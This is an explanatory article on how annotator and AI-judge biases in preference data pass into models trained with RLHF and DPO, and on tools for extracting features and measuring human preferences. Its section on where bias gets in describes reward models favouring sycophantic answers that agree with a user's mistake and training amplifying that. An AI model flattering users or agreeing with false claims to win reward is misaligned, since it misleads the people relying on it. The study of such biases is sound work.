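# Detecting and correcting annotator and judge biases in models trained on preference feedback

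## How a bias can pass from annotators or judges into a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives the model its fluency and most of its knowledge, but it also leads the model to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and useless material. Developers therefore train it further on judgements about responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant method for this. In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly.

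A language model trained on preference comparisons tends to produce more of whatever annotators or judges favor. Developers hope that this is accuracy and helpfulness, but it can also be length, bullet points, technical vocabulary or agreement with the user. A slight preference for one of these in the labels can become a strong one in the finished model.

### One prompt, two responses, one label

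*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes the example question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One response names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a plain sentence, and the other gives the same benefits as a numbered list. An annotator, a person who labels the data, reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make a preference pair, and a training set may hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs.

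Developers collect comparisons instead of scores out of ten because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. But the label records only which response won, not why. An annotator who chose a response formatted as a list may have found it easier to scan, or may just have thought it looked more thorough. Every later stage has to infer the reason from many such choices, and it can infer the wrong one.

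### From labels to scores

The next stage fits a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and response. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

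where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For the exercise question:

- list scores 1.5, prose scores 0.5: the gap is 1.0, and the predicted chance that the list wins is 73%;
- list scores 1.5, prose scores 1.5: the gap is 0, and the chance is 50%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. The probability of a label depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

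The formula can also be used to calculate a score gap from annotators' choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data of several public reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two responses had structured formatting, annotators chose the structured one 65.5% of the time. If the responses had differed in nothing else, the Bradley-Terry model would imply a score gap of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64, in favour of structure. Real pairs differ in other ways too, so 0.64 is only an illustration.

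### From scores to behaviour

Now the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With no restraint the model would run off toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for leaving its starting point. The quantity that training maximises, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is

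average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. β controls how strongly that departure is penalized. In the exact solution to this problem, the ideal trained model gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

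Suppose the starting model answers the exercise question with a list half the time, and every list scores 0.64 above every prose answer. With β at 1, lists make up 65.5% of the ideal model's answers, the same as the annotators' rate. With β at 0.1, the value Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used in their own training runs in *From Lists to Emojis*, the odds in favour of a list are 1.9 raised to the tenth power, or roughly 600 to 1. Lists then make up 99.8% of the answers, even though the annotators chose prose about a third of the time. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and actual scores for lists and prose overlap, so a share of 99.8% is unlikely in practice. But a model can still favour one format much more strongly than the annotators do, even when the reward model has learnt their tastes perfectly.

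Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around so that it gives the reward in terms of the language model itself:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to one prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from preference pairs:

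−log σ(β × log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β × log(π(l) / π₀(l))),

with w the preferred response and l the other. Each training step raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is cheaper and more stable than the two-stage method, but it offers no protection against a lean in the labels. In the ideal case both methods have the same optimum, and so the same lopsided answer to the exercise question.

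### Feeding the result back

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that the preference pairs are collected before training starts. As the model changes, its responses look less and less like those in the data, and the old labels become a poor guide. Online preference learning addresses this by working in rounds. In each round, the current model writes two new responses to each prompt in a batch, the pairs are labeled, and the model trains on them. The updated model then starts the next round.

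In Iterative DPO, the labels come from an external reward model and the training step is ordinary DPO. Other versions get the labels from the model being trained. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses SPA, which takes each label from the reward implicit in the model's own probabilities. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes self-rewarding models, where one model writes the responses and also acts as the judge, meaning it is prompted to say which response is better. Fresh human labels in every round would be ideal, but Dong and colleagues point out that open-source developers usually cannot afford them.

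Repeated rounds of labelling and training improve a model, but they can also let a small bias build up. If the labels favour lists a little, the next model writes a few more lists, and the same labeller rewards those in turn. For a feature that is either present or absent, the process slows once nearly every response has it, because comparing two lists doesn't show whether the labeller prefers lists. Length has no such limit. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 labelled pairs and then ran four online rounds of 5,000 prompts each. Its average response grew from 1,409 characters to 1,709 under Iterative DPO and 2,412 under SPA. Its win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length also rose, from about 10% to 13% and 14% respectively, so the model improved by that measure even as its responses got longer.

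### Where a bias gets in

A bias can first enter a model through the annotators' choices. Much of the research on this concerns sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user already believes, for which OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite earlier evidence that annotators favour responses matching the user's views even after controls for truthfulness. They suggest that annotators may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, this preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also starts from the premise that training can absorb and amplify an annotator's bias, but looks for the source in changes in the annotators' own state.

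Bias can also enter through the model that generalises from people's choices or stands in for them. Zhang and colleagues found that a small amount of biased data can skew a reward model. They removed every example containing a list from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the version with a list won. They tested the resulting reward models on pairs of responses that were identical except for the list. With no added pairs, the reward model preferred the list version 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. Doubling the number of added pairs from there raised it by only two more points. Removing the examples that contain a feature does not reliably remove a bias towards it, however. A reward model trained on data with every bold example removed still favoured bold text 57.5% of the time.

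When an AI judge replaces human annotators, its biases enter the training data directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts two widely used datasets, hh-rlhf, which people labelled, and UltraFeedback, which uses AI feedback as a cheaper source. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually prefers longer responses, bold text and lists more strongly than people do, and that it also favours emojis and hyperlinks, which people do not. Reward models also rely on surface features more than people do. Research papers can blur the distinction between human and AI labels. Kim and colleagues, for instance, treat their UltraFeedback labels as human preferences, so their experiments actually start from GPT-4's preferences.

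Finally, optimisation can amplify a bias already present in the scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that, at the exact solution given earlier, training increases a behaviour on a prompt exactly when that behaviour correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses. The size of the change also depends on how much those responses vary in the behaviour. If the starting model never endorses a false claim, training has nothing to amplify. They tested the direction of the effect on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts, public reward models gave a higher average score to responses that agreed with the user than to responses that corrected the error. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

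How much bias a model picks up also depends on how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased a reward model toward bold text and lists, then used it to compare offline and online DPO on the same total number of prompts. One online round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much format bias as offline training on all 60,000, and later rounds produced more.

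### When a preference counts as a bias

A bias here means a reliance on a feature beyond what people want, or a reliance they would reject on reflection. A preference for lists is not necessarily a bias, since people may want lists, and probably do for cooking steps. Calling a preference a bias requires a reference to compare it with, and researchers use different ones. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% preference rate as unbiased when two responses differ only in format, while Bharadwaj and colleagues say that an ideal judge should match the human rate. If a judge and people both pick the list 65% of the time, the judge is biased by the first standard but not by the second. The 50% standard is a good test of whether format alone can change a score, but the human rate is a better guide to whether anything needs correcting.

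The human rate also raises the question of which humans to ask, and in what role. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators might have. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If the designers dislike lists and the annotators like them, annotators in the first role are wrong and the designers may overrule them, whereas in the third role the annotators' choice stands, provided they are a representative group.

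*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotation responses often don't represent a genuine preference. In the paper's experiments, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from harm ratings and may not hold for formatting, but the result is a reason not to treat a majority of quick judgments as conclusive evidence of what people want.

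### Feature share and feature effect

Feature share is the fraction of responses in which a feature is present, or is the dominant one of its kind. It is easy to confuse with feature effect, which is how much the feature changes the chance that someone prefers a response when other measured factors are equal.

A feature can be common among preferred responses even if annotators don't prefer it. In a hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs, both responses contain a list in 80 pairs and only one does in the other 20. If annotators choose the list in 10 of those 20, lists appear in 90 of the 100 preferred responses, but the pairs show no preference for lists. A judge can also strongly prefer a feature that is rare in the data. Zhang and colleagues report that bold text can appear in fewer than 2% of a dataset's responses, yet GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of pairs that differed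 in nothing else.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring such traits, reports each trait's relevance (roughly, how often it comes into play) and its strength. Most traits had similar strength across three sets of human feedback, but the relevance of structured formatting ranged from 0.20 in conversations about value-laden topics to 0.71 in general chat.

Drift in a trained model is a change in how often a feature, such as a list, appears in its responses, while a judge's bias is the effect of that feature on the judge's ratings. The share of responses with lists could rise because the judge overrates lists or because a new batch of prompts asks for instructions, so the rise alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

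This determines the order of work. Extraction comes first, because even lists can't be counted without a rule for recognising them, and hedging and flattery are harder to recognise. The human reference comes second, because the judge has to be tested against it. Measuring the trained model's outputs shows whether its feature shares have drifted and by how much, but not why. The cause has to be found before any correction, since relabelling the data will do little if the labels were sound and the drift came from excessive optimisation during training.

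## Choosing the features and extracting them from text

A short program can count words, emojis, bold phrases and lines that begin with a bullet or a number, and it will return the same count every time. This is enough for a developer who cares only about length and formatting. But the program can't detect whether a response hedges, flatters the user or talks down to a beginner, so researchers use a language model for those features. Below, "extractor" means a language model prompted to label the features of a response, unlike a judge, which picks the better response.

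The extractor needs to know what to look for. Researchers either write a list of features in advance or derive one from the data.

### Writing the list in advance

Kim and colleagues wanted to keep the mix of features in a model's responses steady during online preference learning. Their method, Preference Feature Preservation (PFP), starts from 25 features in five domains, which they took over from an earlier project called Janus:

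| Domain | Features |
|---|---|
| Style | clarity, conciseness, format, vividness, consistency |
| Tone | formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging, familiar |
| Harmlessness | sensitivity, safety, accuracy, morality, trustworthiness |
| User's background knowledge | basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert |
| Informativeness | relevance, practicality, depth, creativity, efficiency |

GPT-4o extracts the features and must choose exactly one in each of the five domains. It uses one of two prompts, depending on the material.

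For a preference pair, GPT-4o reads the user's prompt, both responses and the label. Taking one domain at a time, it must work out why the preferred response won and name the feature that the annotator probably likes. A response from a trained model has no rejected response to compare it with, so GPT-4o reads it alone. It is told that a person selected this response and must name the feature that person was probably prioritising.

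The answers to these two questions are not directly comparable. Suppose that both responses to the question about exercise are numbered lists, and that the winner explains the benefits more clearly. An extractor asked about the pair should pick clarity as the style feature, since format can't explain why one list beat another. It may well pick format if asked about the winner alone, because the list is what stands out first. If a researcher used the first question to measure feature shares in the training pairs and the second to measure them in the trained model's responses, format would seem to have become more common even if the writing hadn't changed. Kim and colleagues' charts of the training pairs and of the trained models differ in this way, and they also use different sets of prompts. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem when they measure drift by labelling single responses from both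 the initial model and the later ones.

Another weakness of the pair question is that GPT-4o is told which response won and has to supply a reason, so it will supply one even if the annotator clicked at random. The counts also don't measure feature effects. GPT-4o named depth as the informativeness feature in 65% of the training pairs, but this doesn't show how often the deeper response lost, because a pair in which it lost would be recorded as a preference for something else, such as efficiency.

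Allowing only one choice per domain hides more information. It works for background knowledge, where the options form a scale from basic to expert, but a response can be clear, concise and well formatted at once. Suppose GPT-4o labels 60 of 100 responses "clarity" and 40 "format". After another round of training, 20 more responses have prominent headings, and the labels become 40 "clarity" and 60 "format", even though the responses are just as clear as before. There is also no "none of these" option, so a pancake recipe still gets a harmlessness feature. And the "format" label doesn't distinguish a preference for lists from a preference for plain paragraphs.

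The 25 features do not include length, flattery or agreement with the user. Kim and colleagues measure length separately and acknowledge that a predefined list can't remove every bias.

*Feedback Forensics* uses a longer list of 40 traits, including verbosity, bold text, confidence, compliments to the user and agreement with the user even when the user is wrong. The traits come from published work on annotation biases, online discussions of how models differ, and features found by automatic methods. The question is also looser. For each pair and trait, the extractor chooses the response that shows the trait more, or answers "both" or "none". It is not given the information about which response won. One prompt covers many traits, which keeps costs low. All the new annotations for the paper's 2025 version cost slightly less than 100 dollars.

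The toolkit then compares the extractor's picks with the annotators' choices. Relevance is the fraction of pairs in which the extractor picked a side. Within those, and leaving out ties, let p be the fraction in which the annotator chose the same response. The toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, so chance agreement is one half, and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, reduces to

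κ = 2p − 1, with strength = κ × relevance.

For structured formatting on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, relevance was 0.71 and κ was 0.24, which multiply to a strength of 0.17. The κ of 0.24 means that the more structured response won about 62% of the time. Ranking features by strength can hide rare but strong biases. Offensiveness had a κ of 0.74 on the same data but a relevance of only 0.01, so its strength was 0.01. Developers can find such biases by reading κ and relevance separately. Neither number holds other features constant, so a κ for formatting may partly reflect length.

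Asking which of two responses shows more of a feature works well for studying how features affect preferences, because a preference label is also a comparison. But it can't measure the share of responses that have the feature. If every response in a dataset flatters the user, the extractor will still pick the slightly more flattering one in each pair, or answer "both". To measure the share, it's better to show the extractor one response at a time and ask a yes-or-no question about each feature. Features then don't compete with each other, as they do under PFP's single choice.

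### Deriving the list from the data

A fixed list of features includes only those its writer thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, WIMHF, that finds the features before naming them.

It begins with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long row of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each preference pair, Movva and colleagues embed the two responses, leave out the prompt, and subtract:

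d = e(A) − e(B).

The result is a row of 1,536 numbers that encodes how the responses differ, but a person could not say what any one number stands for.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, converts d into a form that people can read. Its encoder computes 32 feature values from d, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of d from those values. The network keeps only the largest values in each training batch, an average of four per pair, and sets the rest to zero. Because so few values remain, the network rebuilds d most accurately when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means that response A shows more of the feature, a negative value means that response B shows more, and zero means that the two don't differ in it.

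At this point the features are only numbered. To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and ask for the single concept that separates A from B in all of them. They repeat this with different pairs until they have five candidate descriptions. GPT-5-mini then tests each candidate on 300 other pairs in which the feature is active, marking whether the description fits A better (+1), B better (−1) or neither (0). The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, but drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

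Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed, and 18 of those were distinct from one another. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of compressing data, only 4.9 passed, so the autoencoder clearly helps. But the test is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The mean fidelity was 0.33, and a description with that fidelity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a description.

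They also checked whether the features predict what annotators choose. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly picked pair that A won above one that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, a simple regression on the features scored 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. The features recover about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, but this share ranges from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, a reward model could pick up a bias that none of the 32 features describes.

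Part of that gap may come from leaving out the prompt, since whether a response answers the user's question depends on both texts. When Movva and colleagues let the prompt and response embeddings interact, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. WIMHF is therefore unsuitable for testing whether annotators reward correct answers or merely confident ones.

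One check uses Community Alignment, a dataset in which some annotators explained their choices in writing. These explanations are not part of WIMHF's input. GPT-5 compared 5,000 of them with the features active in the same pair, and 60.4% matched at least one, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. For example, one annotator wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to follow, and the most active feature for that pair was the use of an itemised list.

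The 27-point difference is good evidence that the features concern things people notice, but the 33.3% shows that some descriptions are broad enough to match almost anything. The test also can't show that a feature's direction is correct, because a match ignores direction. For example, "does not discuss AI" counts as matching an annotator who enjoyed the discussion of AI. Three outside machine-learning researchers rated all 47 of the predictive features they saw as clear and 41 as helpful, but they were rating the wording of the descriptions, not their fit to the pairs.

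Because the autoencoder never uses the labels, a developer can run it before paying for any, to see which features vary within pairs and so which preferences the labels could reveal. Annotators for Community Alignment and for PRISM, a dataset about contested topics, had the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values, but the features found in the two datasets differ. In PRISM, whose responses came from 21 models, the features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with the topic or declines. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four deliberately varied answers to each prompt, and the features concern content, such as budget versus luxury or practical steps versus changes of mindset. One of them is the mention of environmental sustainability, which annotators disliked and which few people would have listed as a possible bias.

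### Asking a model for principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model gives feedback according to a written set of principles. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the feedback and looks for principles that would reproduce it. Formally, the aim is to find the set of at most n principles under which a language model's choices agree with as many of the original labels as possible.

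The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair with its label and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The researchers keep one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and says which response it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
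5. The researchers drop principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, rank the others by correct minus incorrect votes, and keep the best n.

The first step, like PFP's pair question, can lead the model to invent a reason for whatever choice it sees. The fourth step makes the method more trustworthy than PFP's labels, because a made-up reason will usually fail on other pairs. It also counts the pairs in which a principle points to the losing response, which PFP never does. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the surviving list is still only one of many that could fit.

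Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method on each dataset. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted preferences, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. In a joint regression, which measures what each feature adds beyond the others, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for headings and lists on Chatbot Arena and tended to produce broad principles, such as giving specific and direct answers. On one safety dataset, it had more significant features than WIMHF in the joint regression, 8 to 4. Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful, but their examples fit the way the two methods work. A model that reads one pair at a time tends to give a general reason, whereas the autoencoder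 looks for differences that recur across the whole dataset.

Feature discovery works well for a new dataset, or for a model that behaves oddly in a way nobody can name, but less well for comparisons over time. Movva and colleagues reran WIMHF on HH-RLHF with another embedding model and found similar but not identical features. In one match they list, the closest counterpart to a feature about declining to help with harmful or rude requests was a feature about short, unspecific replies. A developer who rediscovered the features after each round of training could therefore mistake a change in the feature list for a change in the model.

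A sensible compromise is to discover features once, read enough examples to trust the descriptions, and then freeze the list. Movva and colleagues did much the same to compare datasets. They chose a dozen general features and used GPT-5-mini to label which response showed each feature more, for 10,000 pairs from each dataset. The Feedback Forensics toolkit uses essentially the same comparison and can also take its traits from Inverse Constitutional AI.

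### How often extractors are wrong

Every method so far ends with a language model labeling the features in each response. If those labels are wrong, the feature shares and effects will be wrong too, however careful the later statistics are.

*Feedback Forensics* tests this directly. One of the researchers labelled 100 random pairs from Chatbot Arena for ten traits, without seeing the extractor's answers. For each trait, he first decided whether it applied to the pair, then which response showed it more. The table gives the results for Gemini-2.5-Flash with one vote per pair, as in the toolkit's main experiments. The first column of figures comes from the larger Chatbot Arena sample.

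| Trait | Extractor picks a side | Agreement on whether the trait applies | Agreement on which response shows it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 96% | 72% | 90% |
| More structured formatting | 71% | 67% | 88% |
| More concise | 47% | 63% | 91% |
| More confident statements | 43% | 61% | 80% |
| More polite | 42% | 74% | 82% |
| More factually correct | 30% | 86% | 61% |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | 26% | 77% | 67% |
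| Ends with a follow-up question | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| More avoidant tone | 11% | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses to answer | 7% | 98% | 100% |

Agreement on which response shows a trait more averaged 86%. When several votes had to be unanimous, GPT-5-mini reached 92% but cost more, while GPT-4o-mini reached only 68%, so agreement depends heavily on the choice of extractor.

The figures for rare traits look better than they are. If refusals matter in about 7% of pairs, an extractor that never reported one would still agree with a person about 93% of the time on whether the trait applies. The 100% in the last column is then based on about seven pairs, and seven correct out of seven is compatible with a true rate as low as 60%. For verbosity, the extractor reported a difference in nearly every pair, while the person often saw no difference worth recording. The extractor is instructed to vote even when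 unsure, which probably explains much of this gap.

One person's labels can't show whether people agree about these traits. The ten traits also don't include compliments or agreement with the user, so the test doesn't show how well the extractor detects sycophancy.

Extraction errors unrelated to the annotators' choices do limited harm. They make real effects look smaller than they are and hide some entirely. If the extractor picks the wrong response in a fraction e of pairs, κ is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Taking the human labels as correct, a true κ of 0.50 would be measured as 0.38 for structured formatting and only 0.11 for factual correctness.

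Extraction errors are much worse if the extractor and the judge share a bias. Suppose that politeness doesn't affect which response people or the judge choose. In 60% of pairs, the extractor correctly identifies the more polite response, which people and the judge each choose half the time. In the other 40%, it can't distinguish the two by politeness and labels whichever response it prefers as more polite. The judge, a related model, chooses that response in 80% of these unclear pairs, while people choose it in 60%. The judge will then seem to choose the more polite response in 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62% of all pairs, and people in 54%. A researcher would report that the judge overrates politeness, even though the difference comes entirely from the extractor's labels.

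There are signs that real extractors do this. In Feedback Forensics, the extractor tended to label the same response more factually correct, more structured, more verbose and more confident. Careful answers may really have all these qualities, but the researchers suspect that the extractor's own biases exaggerate the link. The low agreement on factual correctness somewhat supports that suspicion. If a neat list makes an answer look correct to the extractor, a judge's preference for lists can be mistaken for a preference for accuracy.

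Findeis and colleagues found that a model's own preferences can also override its instructions. They reversed every label in a set of human preferences, so that the worse response always won, and had GPT-4o write principles from the reversed data. When GPT-4o applied these principles to new pairs, its agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% to 66%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. Newer models follow instructions better, but an extractor still has to label features without letting its own preferences affect the answer.

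The studies above do not rule out biases shared by the models they use. Kim and colleagues use GPT-4o to explain GPT-4's preferences, and they report no comparison of GPT-4o's feature labels with a person's. WIMHF uses models from the GPT-5 family to write the descriptions, score their fidelity and decide whether they match the annotators' explanations. A misunderstanding common to that family could go undetected through all three stages.

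### Checking an extractor before relying on it

Hand-made labels are the best protection against extractor errors. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain too few examples of rare features, so it makes more sense to sample separately for each feature, with perhaps 50 pairs in which the extractor chose one response and 50 in which it marked the feature as not applicable. Two people should label the pairs without seeing the extractor's answers or the original preference. If the extractor agrees with the labels on 90% of 50 pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If the two people agree only 70% of the time about which response is more confident, the definition of confidence needs work before anyone attributes errors to the extractor.

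The extractor should also read every sampled pair twice, with the responses in the opposite order the second time, because some models favor whichever response comes first. Shuffling the responses, as Feedback Forensics does, keeps this bias from skewing the totals, but the bias still adds noise, and only reading each pair in both orders shows how much. When the two readings contradict each other, the safest label is "neither".

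Next, a second extractor from a different developer should label the same pairs, and a person should read the pairs on which the two disagree. Agreement between the extractors doesn't prove that they are accurate, since models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. The second extractor is still useful for studying a judge. If the judge seems to favour a feature more than people do with one extractor's labels but not with the other's, the result isn't safe to act on. For the same reason, the judge should not serve as its own extractor.

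The hand labels also show whether the extractor's mistakes tend to favour the response that the judge chose. If about half of them do, the mistakes mostly weaken the measured effects. If 80% do, the extractor probably shares the judge's preferences, and any bias measured for that feature is suspect.

The results should report all of these figures separately for each feature. The 86% average in Feedback Forensics hides the 61% for factual correctness, which is too low to support any claim about whether a judge rewards accuracy.

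## Establishing what people prefer

There is no single standard of human preference, because people's choices vary across datasets and tasks, people disagree with each other, and some of their choices are mistakes. Whether a judge looks biased can therefore depend on which human choices it is compared with.

### What a dataset can measure

If both responses in every pair are numbered lists, the labels can't show whether annotators like lists. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences (the features that differ within pairs) from its expressed preferences (the features that predict the labels).

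Rare differences cause a milder version of the same problem. If a feature differs in 1% of 10,000 pairs, its estimated effect depends on 100 labels, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about ten percentage points. A finding of "no significant effect" could then mean that people don't care about the feature, or only that they rarely saw pairs that differed in it. If too few pairs differ in a feature, generating pairs that do makes more sense than labeling more of the same kind.

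### From labels to feature effects

Once a feature varies, the labels can show how it relates to people's choices. For each feature that their autoencoder finds, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, positive when response A shows more of it, and ℓ is A's word count minus B's. They rescale both to have a standard deviation of 1, so an increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies A's odds of winning by exp(β). The γℓ term holds length constant. Without it, a preference for long responses could be mistaken for a preference for lists, since lists often make a response longer.

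To get a number that is easier to read, they replace z with D, which is 1 if A shows more of the feature and 0 if B does, and leave out pairs that don't differ in it. The change in win rate is then the average, over the remaining pairs, of

σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ).

This is the difference between A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature and when B does, with length held constant. If the responses are equally long and their order is random, a change of +19% therefore means that the response with the feature wins about 59.5% of the time, not 69%, and the other wins 40.5%, a gap of 19 points.

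The length control assumes that each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found instead that annotators preferred longer responses only until repetition became a problem. If that holds elsewhere, some of the effect of length will remain in the estimates for other features.

The regression also can't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability is associated with a −34% change in win rate. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators dislike the environment, since 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, and the regression doesn't control for relevance. For example, when a beginner asked for help building a website, the rejected response began with the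 environmental impact of web hosting.

A reward model can still learn the association, and may then penalize sustainability where it is relevant. The regression is therefore a good guide to what a model might learn from the labels, but a weaker one to what people want.

### Differences between datasets and tasks

The table shows some of the effects Movva and colleagues found. The last column gives the share of pairs in which each feature was active.

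| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (LMArena) | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena (LMArena) | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
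| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8% | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | −48% | 16% |

People preferred structured formatting and direct, relevant answers across the datasets, but most other preferences were specific to one or a few datasets. Chatbot Arena users voted against refusals even when the request was toxic and the other response was unsafe, whereas HH-RLHF annotators preferred the refusal. If a developer used Chatbot Arena votes as the reference, a judge that favours those refusals would look biased, so the developer might relabel such pairs first.

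Movva and colleagues also compared a dozen general features across the datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Chatbot Arena and in a dataset of Reddit comments, but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it on Chatbot Arena, but had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion. *Feedback Forensics* reports a similar reversal for agreeing with a user who is wrong. The agreeing response won about 64% of the time on Chatbot Arena (κ = 0.29) and 32% on MultiPref, another set of human comparisons (κ = −0.36). These figures cover only the pairs where the trait applied, which were 5% of Chatbot Arena and 2% of MultiPref.

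The directions of these effects are easier to compare than their sizes. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues kept only the comparison between the best and worst of four responses. For Reddit, they required the winning comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the losing one. Both rules remove close comparisons, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would in ordinary pairs.

Measured preferences also depend on the extractor. For refusals on Chatbot Arena, *Feedback Forensics* reports a κ of −0.75, while Movva and colleagues report a change in win rate of −31%. These measures are on the same scale when two responses are equally long, since both then equal the feature's win rate minus its loss rate. Refusals won about one time in eight by the first figure and about one in three by the second. The toolkit's extractor found a difference in refusal in only 7% of pairs, while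 the autoencoder's feature was active in 16%, so the autoencoder may be including partial refusals that users mind less. A judge has to be scored with the same extractor as the people it is compared with, or a difference like this one could be mistaken for bias.

*Feedback Forensics* compares tasks by strength, or κ times relevance. If a trait applies in 80% of pairs and the response that shows it more wins 60% of those, its strength is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. On Chatbot Arena, the strengths for three kinds of writing were:

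| Trait | Professional email | CVs and cover letters | Songwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| More concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| More formal | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| More structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Across the whole site, the strength of verbosity is 0.16, and verbosity differs in 96% of pairs. If it differs equally often within each task, the more verbose response won about 60% of the songwriting pairs but only 48% of the email pairs. A judge that scored 0.16 both overall and on emails would match the overall reference but overrate verbosity in emails by 0.19.

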